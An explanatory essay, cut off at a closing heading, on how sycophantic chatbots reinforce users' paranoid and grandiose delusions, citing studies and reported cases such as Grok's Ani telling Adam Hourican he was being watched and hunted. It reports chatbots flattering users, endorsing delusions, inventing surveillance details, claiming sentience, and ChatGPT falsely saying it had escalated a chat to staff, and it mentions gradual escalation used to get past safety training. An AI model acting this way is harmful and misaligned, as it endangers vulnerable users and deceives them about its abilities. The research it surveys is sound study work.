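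The next morning she writes, "If they're in my phone, what else should I look for?" The chatbot tells her to look for dropped calls and for people who know things she hasn't told them. That afternoon a call drops, and a former colleague asks how her claim is going. She reports both to the chatbot, which replies, "That fits the pattern we've identified. They appear to be listening to your calls." She then asks how to stop them, no longer saying "if", and the chatbot answers.

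By now she is fairly sure, but neither she nor the chatbot has learned anything about the phone. The chatbot's first reply ignored the doubt in her message, "it's probably nothing". The chatbot then told her which everyday events to look for, and she would probably have found some whether or not anyone was listening. The "pattern" was the chatbot's own earlier suggestion. Each reply started from how sure she already was and made her a little surer.

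A duller first reply might have ended the story. Phone batteries wear out, and the settings page shows which apps use the most power.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of loop "bidirectional belief amplification" and compares it to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classic description, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close to them who isn't psychotic. A chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, and the latest diagnostic manuals no longer list *folie à deux* as a separate condition. Although the comparison is loose, a user and a chatbot can still amplify a belief between them.

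### Why chatbots tend to agree

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user even when this makes its replies less accurate. One cause is preference training, in which the model learns from raters' choices between replies. This training can also reward replies that sound confident.

Suppose that when two replies are otherwise equally good, raters choose the more agreeable one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In a common version of this training, a program learns to score replies in a way that matches the raters' choices. Developers then train the model to score well without moving too far from its original behaviour. If that training worked perfectly, the result would be

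new odds of agreeing = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

where β is a number that controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that used to agree half the time would then agree about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this and includes other goals, but a mild preference among raters can clearly become a strong tendency in the model.

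In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; a version appeared in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how much chatbots agree with users and how this affects people. Across 11 models, chatbots affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got a sycophantic model were more convinced they were right, and less willing to repair the conflict, than people who got a less agreeable one. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. In the phone example, the chatbot never suggested that the colleague might have heard about the wage claim at work.

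Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Training chatbots on ordinary users' ratings will therefore tend to make them more agreeable. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, so the second may have caused some of the difference in certainty by making people doubt themselves. The conflicts were also ordinary disputes, in which the user knew most of the facts.

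Flattery and acceptance of a false premise don't always go together. A chatbot could tell the woman that she is wonderfully observant and still say that the battery is probably old. It could also treat the monitoring as a fact in a dry, professional tone, and that reply would do more to support the story.

### Fiction, long conversations and memory

A novelist writing about hidden watchers and coded signals wants a chatbot to continue in the same style, but the same behavior causes problems when a user believes the watchers and signals are real.

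A model can even justify taking part in such a story. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how models reply to real conversations in which users had become deluded. They inspected the written reasoning of a large Qwen model and found that it often treated these conversations as creative writing, metaphor or role-play, and therefore as allowed. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be scientifically sentient but was "alive" within the narrative. A reader who saw only the reply would not know about that distinction.

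Users can lose track of the distinction between fiction and reality too. In chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, one user began by writing a screenplay with a chatbot and had it play a recurring character. The user developed romantic feelings for the chatbot after it produced love letters.

Long conversations add to the problem because they give the model more of the story to continue. The original ChatGPT had a context window, the amount of text a model can use at once, of about 3,000 words, so the start of a conversation soon dropped out. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models can now use over a million tokens. It also points out that people have deliberately used earlier messages to get past a model's safety training, by starting with harmless requests and escalating slowly. A frightened user could escalate in the same way without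 meaning to.

In the *DelusionEval* test, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, and this rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Adding 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for the amount of delusional content in the earlier replies.

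Stored memory can carry a story into a new chat. If the company's notes about the woman include "user's former employer is monitoring her phone", a new conversation about a slow laptop starts with that claim as background. The note would read the same whether or not the claim was true. Some users also carry context between chats themselves. One person in the logs asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new conversations.

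Researchers have less direct evidence about memory than about long conversations, partly because most tests leave memory out. Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o user messages that had led to delusional replies in real conversations. Of the new replies, 50.3% contained delusional content, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Memory and hidden instructions in the original chats might explain part of the gap. But the researchers had picked those conversations because the replies were bad, so new replies would probably contain less delusional content anyway.

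### Why users feel understood

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it could ask how long they had been unhappy. People confided in it, and Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. The tendency to credit a computer program with human understanding is now called the ELIZA effect.

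Chatbots give people reason to feel understood, because they can summarise a complicated quarrel accurately and connect it to something the user wrote an hour earlier. Most of the 300 Americans in a 2024 survey by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had conscious experiences.

A good summary shows that the program has processed the user's message well, but it gives no reason to think that the program has any information the message left out. Users can easily confuse understanding with outside knowledge, because a friend who understood the woman's situation this well would probably know her employer and might have heard something. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that seeing a mind in the chatbot may change how much weight users give to its answers.

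There is little direct evidence that feeling understood by a chatbot affects people's choices. In Naito and Shirado's box game, a chatbot designed to make people feel understood had no detectable effect on what they chose, although the test was one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. People who talk to a chatbot for months may respond differently.

All 19 users in the logs treated the chatbot as a person at some point. Moore and colleagues found that after a message that did so, the chatbot was 2.3 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. A user who half-suspects that the chatbot is conscious may therefore soon receive what looks like confirmation.

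### How an agreeable chatbot could mislead a rational user

Careful reasoning may not protect a user from a sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly can still become almost certain of something false.

The user wants to know whether a claim is true, and starts at 50%. In each round:

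1. She states an opinion, with a probability equal to her current belief. If she is 70% sure of a claim, she asserts it 70% of the time and its opposite 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each one points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever will most support the opinion she has just stated, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of its two pieces of evidence at random and reports it honestly.
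4. She updates her belief as though the chatbot had been honest.

Each report has a likelihood ratio of (3/5) / (2/5), or 1.5. If she states the false view first and the chatbot supports it, her belief in that view rises from 50% to 60%. That makes her more likely to state it again, and a second supporting report raises her belief to 69%. Her belief passes 99% once she has heard 12 more reports for the false view than against it.

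Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every level of sycophancy. Users almost never became 99% sure of the false view when the chatbot was honest. They did so significantly more often when just 10% of its replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. In that last case, the outcome depended on which view the user happened to state early on.

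They also tried a chatbot that invented claims at random. It misled people too, but less often than the sycophantic one, because its errors didn't follow the user's beliefs.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helped but did not solve the problem, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. When the user states the false view, at least one of the chatbot's two pieces of evidence will support her 64% of the time (1 − (3/5)²), and the chatbot can choose to report that one. An honest chatbot would report supporting evidence only 40% of the time. The woman's chatbot did something similar when it said, truthfully, that monitoring software can drain a battery but left out that old batteries also drain quickly.

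Warning the user also helped only partly. In another version, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and gradually worked out how sycophantic it was. She was fooled far less often, but still more often than with an honest chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic. When the chatbot was more sycophantic than that, she could tell. Sycophancy was harder for her to detect when the chatbot selected true facts than when it made things up. Two men whose delusions drew wide press coverage kept believing them even after they suspected that their chatbots were flattering them.

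The model's weakest premise, at least for claims like the one about the phone, is that the chatbot has evidence to report. Even the user who has been warned assumes that its honest replies contain real information about the question. If she knew that it had no information about her phone, she would give each of its claims about the phone a likelihood ratio of 1, and her belief would not change however often it agreed with her. The model also leaves out anything she could do besides talk to the chatbot, such as checking the phone's battery settings.

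The result also depends on the starting belief of 50%. If she started at 1 in 10,000, she would need 35 more reports for the claim than against it to reach 99%, and under the model's rules she would hardly ever state the suspicion. Real people raise worries that they think are unlikely, and a single reply that takes those worries seriously may shift their beliefs by much more than a ratio of 1.5. The model is therefore a poor guide to how often people are misled in practice, but it does show that careful reasoning is not enough if the user is wrong about where the chatbot's statements come from.

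### What 19 people's logs contain

The most detailed record of real conversations that went wrong comes from Moore and colleagues, who studied 19 chatbot users. These users had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o.

They developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots wrote and had a language model apply them. The table gives the average share of each user's chatbot messages that received a label and how many of the labelled messages human reviewers confirmed in a small check.

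| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Labels upheld in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The figures for grand significance and misrepresented abilities are probably much too high. Those for praise and sentience are more dependable.

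Moore and colleagues report in their summary of the published study that chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. An earlier version gave that figure in one place and "more than 80%" in another. Either figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because the category includes ordinary encouragement and restating what the user said, and a chatbot helping with a job application would often do both. The study has no comparison group of users who came to no harm.

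The earlier version also gave two different figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often chatbots encouraged users who had expressed violent thoughts. The summary of the published study keeps 33.3%. Only 82 messages expressed such thoughts, and only two users sent more than four of them, so the figure may mostly describe those two people's conversations.

Three of the 19 users felt that someone was watching them, and a chatbot persuaded a fourth that they were in danger. These numbers don't show how common such beliefs are among chatbot users, since the participants had come forward because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion.

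After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was over 50% longer. Conversations also tended to last longer after it misrepresented its abilities. Such messages might keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed might also talk for longer and draw more of these messages from the chatbot.

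### Who keeps the story going

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta and colleagues used the logs of 19 users to estimate how much the users and chatbots influenced each other. They marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. They then estimated how much a delusional message raised the odds that later messages would be delusional, and how quickly that influence faded.

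| Earlier messages from | Later message from | Typical increase in the odds | Turns until the influence of one message halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.0 times | 2.5 |
| User | User | 1.5 times | 2.4 |
| Chatbot | User | 1.5 times | 0.8 |
| User | Chatbot | 1.3 times | 0.5 |

A delusional message from a user had a very strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once, so the message typically had little influence over the whole conversation. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on what it wrote next. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, those earlier messages raised the odds of delusional content more than sevenfold.

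This suggests that agreeing with the user is only part of the problem. Once the woman's chatbot has written that her employer is listening, its next replies may stick to that claim even if she begins to doubt it. Mehta and colleagues therefore want tests to check both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

The estimates also bear on whether the chatbots influenced the users or just echoed people who were becoming deluded anyway. The statistical model fitted the logs much better when it allowed for influence from chatbot to user. This is evidence that users and chatbots influenced each other, but it isn't proof. Something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless week, could have affected a user's messages over several days. And if a user and a chatbot discuss a strange theory for an hour, many messages in a row will mention it even if no message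 causes the next. An experiment could settle the question, but it would require researchers to try to induce delusions in people.

### How different models respond

Nicholls and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models in December 2025. One of the researchers had earlier talked to GPT-5 for 116 turns while playing Lee, an isolated and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of evidence.

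The researchers gave each model all of this conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, followed by a new message from Lee. In one message, he considered stopping his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored each of the 200 replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety, without knowing which model had written it. The risk score covers accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score covers challenging the delusion, showing concern, pointing to outside help and calming things down.

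| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

A long conversation history made some models less safe and others safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok's was already 1.65 with no history, when it often seemed to treat Lee's messages as an invitation to write fiction. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 once it had the first 50 turns, because they showed that Lee was unwell and not just being philosophical. It also apologised for the earlier replies and said it should have redirected him more firmly.

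Gemini often discouraged a harmful act while supporting the belief behind it. For instance, it urged Lee to stay on his medication, saying this would protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation. A chatbot taking the same approach with the woman with the phone would tell her, "Don't confront your employer yet, because they'll realise you know." She might avoid a damaging scene at her old office, but she would be more certain that someone was listening.

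The test also suggests that a chatbot can be kind to someone without accepting what they believe. Claude Opus 4.5 was the warmest model with the full history and among the safest overall, while GPT-4o was the least warm of the five and among the riskiest. Training a model to be warmer may still make it more likely to agree, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in 2025 that such training made models less reliable and more sycophantic.

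These results come from one invented user with one delusion, and mostly from a single reply to each message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the small number of models and the loosely controlled script. It also says that the AI was not an object of the delusion, which seems unfair given Anima. *SimAI* (2026) gives the ranking some support. It repeated the evaluation with 42 simulated users and three of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 again did best and GPT-4o worst, with Gemini 3 Pro in between.

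The *DelusionEval* test used real conversations instead. Moore and colleagues took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who reported being harmed, and had newer models write a reply to each user message. GPT-5.1 judged the replies. The table shows how often it found delusional content, which here includes mystical themes and false claims about the chatbot's abilities or sentience.

| Model | Replies with delusional content |
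|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

OpenAI's models got worse between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, then much better. But newer and larger models were not always safer. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user or claimed a special bond in 27.0% of its replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Having GPT-5.4 reason for longer before replying made no clear difference. The judge came from the same company as the best-scoring model in the table, which could have helped that model somewhat but probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

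Each model in this test also continued conversations that had already gone wrong, mostly with GPT-4o. That is a fair test of recovery, but a model that would have pointed the woman to her battery settings in its first reply might never have reached such a conversation. Developers have released newer models since these tests, and the results may not apply to the apps people use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, note that researchers almost never test chatbots through those apps, which can add hidden instructions and memory.

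## Reported cases of chatbots telling users they were watched or in danger

Adam Hourican was using xAI's chatbot, Grok, when it told him that xAI was watching him. He is one of 14 people the BBC interviewed for a 2026 investigation into delusions that followed chatbot use. His case is among the better documented because he recorded many of the conversations and shared them with the BBC.

### What Grok told Adam Hourican

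Hourican is a former civil servant in his fifties who lives alone in Northern Ireland. He tried Grok out of curiosity and became "hooked" after his cat died in early August 2025, according to the BBC text that Hiru News reposted. PC Gamer's *A Grok chatbot convinced someone it had become sentient* reports that he spent up to five hours a day talking to Ani, an animated Grok character with a woman's voice.

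Within days, Ani told him that it could feel, and that he could help it become fully conscious. It said xAI was watching them both. It claimed to have read the logs of a meeting where staff discussed him, and listed the people present, from well-known executives to junior employees. It also named a company in Northern Ireland that it said xAI was paying to follow him. Hourican looked up the names, found they were real, and took this as evidence for the whole story.

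A large drone then hovered over his house for two weeks. He filmed it, and Ani told him it belonged to the surveillance company. His phone also stopped accepting his passcode, which he still can't explain. Late one night in mid-August, Ani said that people were coming to kill him and would make it look like suicide. He sat at his kitchen table with a knife and a hammer, waiting for a van, then took the hammer outside and found the street empty.

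Tangermann's *Grok Convinces Man to Arm Himself* quotes one passage in which Ani gave the drone's call sign as "red fang", its height as 3,000 feet and its last position as 300 yards west of the house.

| What Ani told him | Could he check it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| xAI staff had discussed him at a meeting | No | He had only Ani's word for it |
| The people it named worked for xAI | Yes | He searched for them, and they did |
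| A local company was following him | Only that the company existed | It existed |
| The drone belonged to that company | Only by finding out who was flying it | He filmed it, which didn't show who was flying it |
| The drone's call sign was "red fang" | No | He had only Ani's word for it |
| People were coming to kill him that night | Yes, by waiting somewhere safe | Nobody came |

The claims Hourican could easily check would probably have been true anyway, like the names in the earlier example. The drone is harder to dismiss. A drone that stayed over their house for two weeks would make most people uneasy, even without a chatbot. But Hourican told the BBC, PC Gamer's source, that Ani worked real events into the conversation after he had mentioned them, so its statement about the drone's owner added nothing to what he had seen.

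Only the last claim could be tested quickly and decisively, and even that test could easily have misled him. Hourican told the BBC that if a van had happened to be outside, he would have smashed its front window. Vans often park in streets at night, and he would have taken one as proof that Ani was right and might have attacked a stranger.

Seeing the empty street was not enough to end his delusion. He slowly came out of it weeks later, after reading news stories about other people who had similar experiences with chatbots. The stories didn't mention his street, but they gave him reason to trust Ani less, and therefore to doubt everything it had told him.

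The recordings are good evidence of what Ani said, but the published extracts are less useful for showing who first raised each idea, because they include little of what Hourican said beforehand. Ani could plausibly have raised the threat without much prompting, since Luke Nicholls, who led the comparison of five models described earlier, told the BBC that Grok can slip into role-play with no context and "say terrifying things in the first message". xAI did not respond to the BBC's questions.

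### Recorded words, memories and allegations

Many of the 14 people came to believe that someone was watching them and that they were in danger. The BBC saw chat logs in which chatbots suggested these ideas, agreed with them and embellished them.

In other cases, no log of the most alarming claim is available. A neurologist in Japan, whom the BBC calls Taka, says he suspected there was a bomb in his backpack and ChatGPT confirmed it. He says it told him to leave the bag in a toilet at Tokyo Station and alert the police, who found nothing. He shared only some of his logs, which include a conversation after he met the police but not the one he says he had on the train about the bomb. He was behaving manically that day, so his memory of it may be unreliable. In the logs he shared, ChatGPT calls him a "revolutionary thinker" and urges him to build a medical app.

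Taka later attacked his wife and spent two months in hospital. OpenAI called the incident heartbreaking and said its newer models perform well in sensitive conversations. Etienne Brisson, founder of the support group Human Line Project, told the BBC he had also heard from people who got into trouble with the latest models.

Police say Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. He had a history of mental health problems, according to The Independent. In the months before the deaths, he posted videos of his ChatGPT conversations online, so part of the record is public. Other details of the case come from allegations in court.

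Adams got angry when her son switched off a printer they shared. ChatGPT suggested that her reaction was "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset", according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Fox News' *Parents sue OpenAI, Sam Altman over teen's suicide*. ChatGPT also advised him to disconnect the printer and watch how she responded. He could learn almost nothing from this test, because people get annoyed when someone unplugs their printer, whether or not it is used for surveillance.

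Soelberg also asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt from a Chinese restaurant. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites reports that it found references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. ChatGPT supplied these details in response to a suspicion Soelberg already had.

Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him, and never suggested he see a mental health professional (WTOP, 2025). The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. Without it, nobody outside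 the company can tell how often ChatGPT disagreed with him. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

Joel Gavalas made a similar allegation about Google's chatbot, Gemini, when he sued the company in March 2026 over the suicide of his son Jonathan. According to the complaint, Jonathan sent Gemini a photograph of a car's number plate, and the chatbot pretended to look it up and told him the car belonged to government agents who were following him. Unlike the number plate in the earlier example, this one came from the user, and the chatbot invented only the owner. Google said Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

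Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in May 2025 and came to believe that he had made a major mathematical discovery. When he realised that he hadn't, he asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, and it falsely told him that it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI's staff for review. OpenAI later confirmed to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company who studied the full transcript, that ChatGPT had no way to escalate conversations.

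Brooks had good reason to doubt ChatGPT by then, but he could not tell from the chat whether this statement was true. It was plausible because OpenAI does review some conversations. It was also reassuring, and a user who believes that staff already know about a problem may not contact them, though Brooks did.

### Whether the chatbots caused the delusions

A chatbot might make a healthy person ill. It might also shape the delusions of someone who is already ill, or push them to do something they would not otherwise have done. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

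Several people in these cases, including Hourican and Taka, had no known psychiatric history. Another Grok user, whom the Pulitzer Center calls Jim, had never experienced psychosis or mania, although his life was chaotic at the time. News reports like these usually rely on what people say about their own past, so they are less reliable than clinical case reports, in which doctors have examined the patient.

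*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then asked it for advice on self-development and other personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he had found a way to predict the stock market, which he thought would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

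Doctors found no physical illness or drug use. The mania and delusions gradually resolved after he left hospital, and seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job. His delusions were about his own importance, not surveillance, but Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that a chatbot can help make a healthy person delusional.

A patient's lack of earlier episodes is weaker evidence that a chatbot caused their mania or psychosis than it seems, because everybody who has a first episode has had none before. These illnesses also often begin in young adulthood. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year. At that rate, 800 million chatbot users would have about 200,000 first episodes a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would have discussed their new ideas with a chatbot, so doctors would see cases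 like this one whether or not chatbots cause illness.

The order of events doesn't show whether the chatbot caused the illness either. In the Danish case, heavy use came before severe mania, which fits the chatbot being a cause. But early mania could also lead to heavy use, because people who are becoming manic often sleep less, talk more and start ambitious projects, and a chatbot is available at any hour. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, says that troubling cases typically involve people who use chatbots for hours on end, often in place of human contact, sleep or food. Such use could be a cause of the illness, an early symptom of it, or a symptom that then makes the illness worse.

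Tracking a person's symptoms when they stop using a chatbot, and when they start again, could help to separate these possibilities. Doctors use the same reasoning to judge whether a drug causes a side effect. The woman who believed she was communicating with her dead brother relapsed after going back to ChatGPT. But she had also stopped taking an antipsychotic and had slept badly because of air travel, so the relapse has at least three possible explanations. Taka's case is also hard to interpret. His delusions continued after he stopped using ChatGPT, but an episode can outlast whatever set it off.

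### Old delusions and new machines

Long before chatbots, people had delusions about radio, television, satellites and computer chips. Augustin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people use the technology of their time to explain experiences they don't understand. Someone who now thinks Grok's maker is following him might have thought in 1960 that the radio was talking about him. If chatbots only replaced radios in these delusions, they would change what the delusions are about without making more people delusional.

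Unlike a radio, a chatbot can answer its user. Pollak told the Pulitzer Center that people have long had delusions about machines, but are now probably having them with machines for the first time. He and his co-authors propose that three tendencies of chatbots may combine in an "amplification spiral".

One tendency is sycophancy. A second is linguistic alignment, where a chatbot copies the user's vocabulary and sentence style. This may increase trust. In one analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users gradually came to write more like the model. The third is what the paper calls hyperpersonalized generation, where the chatbot builds new content from the user's history and ideas. The paper's example is the receipt with Soelberg's mother in it. Ani's claim that it could develop a cure for cancer may be another, since Hourican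 had told it that both his parents died of cancer.

There is some evidence for each tendency, but nobody has yet shown that the combination produces delusions, as Augustin and colleagues acknowledge. The theory also doesn't explain why only a minority of users are affected. Augustin and colleagues call a chatbot an amplifier if it worsens an existing illness and a catalyst if it brings on new symptoms in a healthy person. In catalyst cases, they think the process may be closer to joining a cult or adopting a conspiracy theory than to schizophrenia.

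The amplifier role is the more widely accepted of the two. Shah and Morrin, who reported the drug-induced episode described earlier, considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors that affected the man's behaviour, engagement with treatment and mental state, but not the primary cause of the episode. Aarhus University quotes Østergaard as saying that chatbot use appears to contribute significantly to consolidating grandiose delusions and paranoia.

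*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. Augustin and colleagues likewise write that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

That is fair as a statement about illness, but it seems too cautious about particular beliefs and acts. Hourican might still have become frightened that August without Ani, since he was grieving and isolated and there was a drone over his house. But it is very unlikely that he would have come to believe that a specific local company was working for xAI, or gone outside with a hammer that night to meet attackers he had heard about only from Ani. The recordings are strong evidence that the chatbot contributed to that belief and that act, whether or not he would have become ill anyway.

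The same distinction matters in the Soelberg case. His history makes it more likely that he would have been paranoid without ChatGPT, but it is much weaker evidence that he would have interpreted his mother's annoyance over a printer as a sign that she was guarding a surveillance device.

### How common such cases are

There is no good estimate of how many people a chatbot has persuaded that they are being watched. The available figures measure related things, with different denominators.

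| Figure | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Users with possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 million conversations with Claude | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality |
| 38 patients | 53,974 psychiatric patients in Denmark | Patients whose notes suggested possible harm from a chatbot |
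| 414 cases | Unknown | Cases collected by the Human Line Project from 31 countries |

OpenAI published the first figure in October 2025, reporting signs of psychosis or mania in the conversations of about 1 user in 1,400. Augustin and colleagues apply this rate to more than 800 million weekly users and get about half a million people. OpenAI did not diagnose anyone, and the figure includes people who were already ill and whose chatbot may have responded well. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 person in 300 worldwide, so the figure doesn't suggest that ChatGPT users are unusually unwell.

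A weekly figure also leaves the yearly total uncertain. It could be anywhere from about 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if different people did each week. OpenAI could work out the actual number from its own records.

The second figure comes from a January 2026 study by researchers including staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It is a share of conversations, not of users. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 and these conversations happened at random, someone who had 200 conversations a year would have an 18% chance of at least one. But they were much more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters, so a fairly small group of users may account for many of them.

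The Anthropic study is the most relevant of the four to unverifiable claims. Augustin and colleagues describe sycophantic validation as the main way Claude's replies could distort a user's view of reality, followed by "false precision", or specific answers about things the chatbot could not know. The drone called "red fang" would be a good example from another company's model. Users often built on beliefs the chatbot had endorsed and came back for more endorsement, but they rarely asked for help testing a belief. However, the study measured the potential for harm in the text, and users who received such replies may not have believed them.

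The 38 Danish patients also make up 0.07% of all the patients in the study, but the match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence, since many cases are missing from the notes. The researchers searched only for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings, which appeared in 181 of more than 10 million notes. The true number of patients with harmful experiences could be many times higher. But the notes also described 32 patients whose use of chatbots seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness, and staff probably had even less reason to record that kind of use.

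Aarhus University reports that entries about potentially harmful chatbot use clearly increased over time. More people were using chatbots in that period, and news coverage may have made staff more likely to ask about chatbots, so the increase doesn't show that they were becoming more harmful.

The Human Line Project's cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because there is no count of all the people who had similar conversations. Someone who had the same conversations and dismissed them would have had no reason to contact the project.

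### What would settle the question of cause

Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that Østergaard wants clinicians to publish more case reports, with their patients' consent. These would provide better diagnoses than news stories do, but even many case reports would not show how many of the patients would have become ill without using a chatbot.

Shah and Morrin call for studies that follow whole populations over time. Researchers would record people's chatbot use, sleep and mental health at the start, then see who became ill. A study of this kind would have to be large because first episodes are rare. If p₁ and p₂ are the yearly risks in two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

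n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If heavy chatbot use doubled the risk of psychosis from 25 to 50 in 100,000, researchers would need to follow about 94,000 heavy users and 94,000 other people for a year to detect it. They could do this in countries with national health registers. They would also need to measure early symptoms often enough to see whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first, because people who are about to become ill may start using chatbots more.

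Randomly assigning people to different chatbots would avoid this problem without anyone trying to make people delusional. A company with a less agreeable version could give it first to a random 10 million users and compare them with 10 million who still had the old one. At a weekly rate of 0.07%, about 7,000 people in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Even a 5% reduction, or 350 people, would be about three times the typical chance difference between the groups.

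But the company would need to look beyond its own chats. A man who believes he is being followed may stop mentioning it to a chatbot that disagrees with him, or switch to another. The signs would then disappear from the company's data while he stayed just as frightened. Linking the experiment to medical records or follow-up interviews, with users' permission, would show whether people were better off.

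Companies may already have some of the data needed to test whether a chatbot's replies lead users to believe they are being watched, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Two users can type nearly the same worry about a van, and one will get a reply that treats it as surveillance while the other gets one that mentions builders. If the conversation so far is the same, which reply a user gets depends on chance, not on how ill the user is. Researchers could have the model answer the same message many times to estimate how likely each kind of reply was, then compare users who received one or the other. If those who got the frightening reply were more likely to believe a week later that someone was watching them, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the users themselves.

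## What reduces misplaced trust

Several remedies for misplaced trust partly work, but researchers have mostly tested them on people who were answering quiz questions, planning meals or discussing politics, not on people who thought someone was outside their house.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

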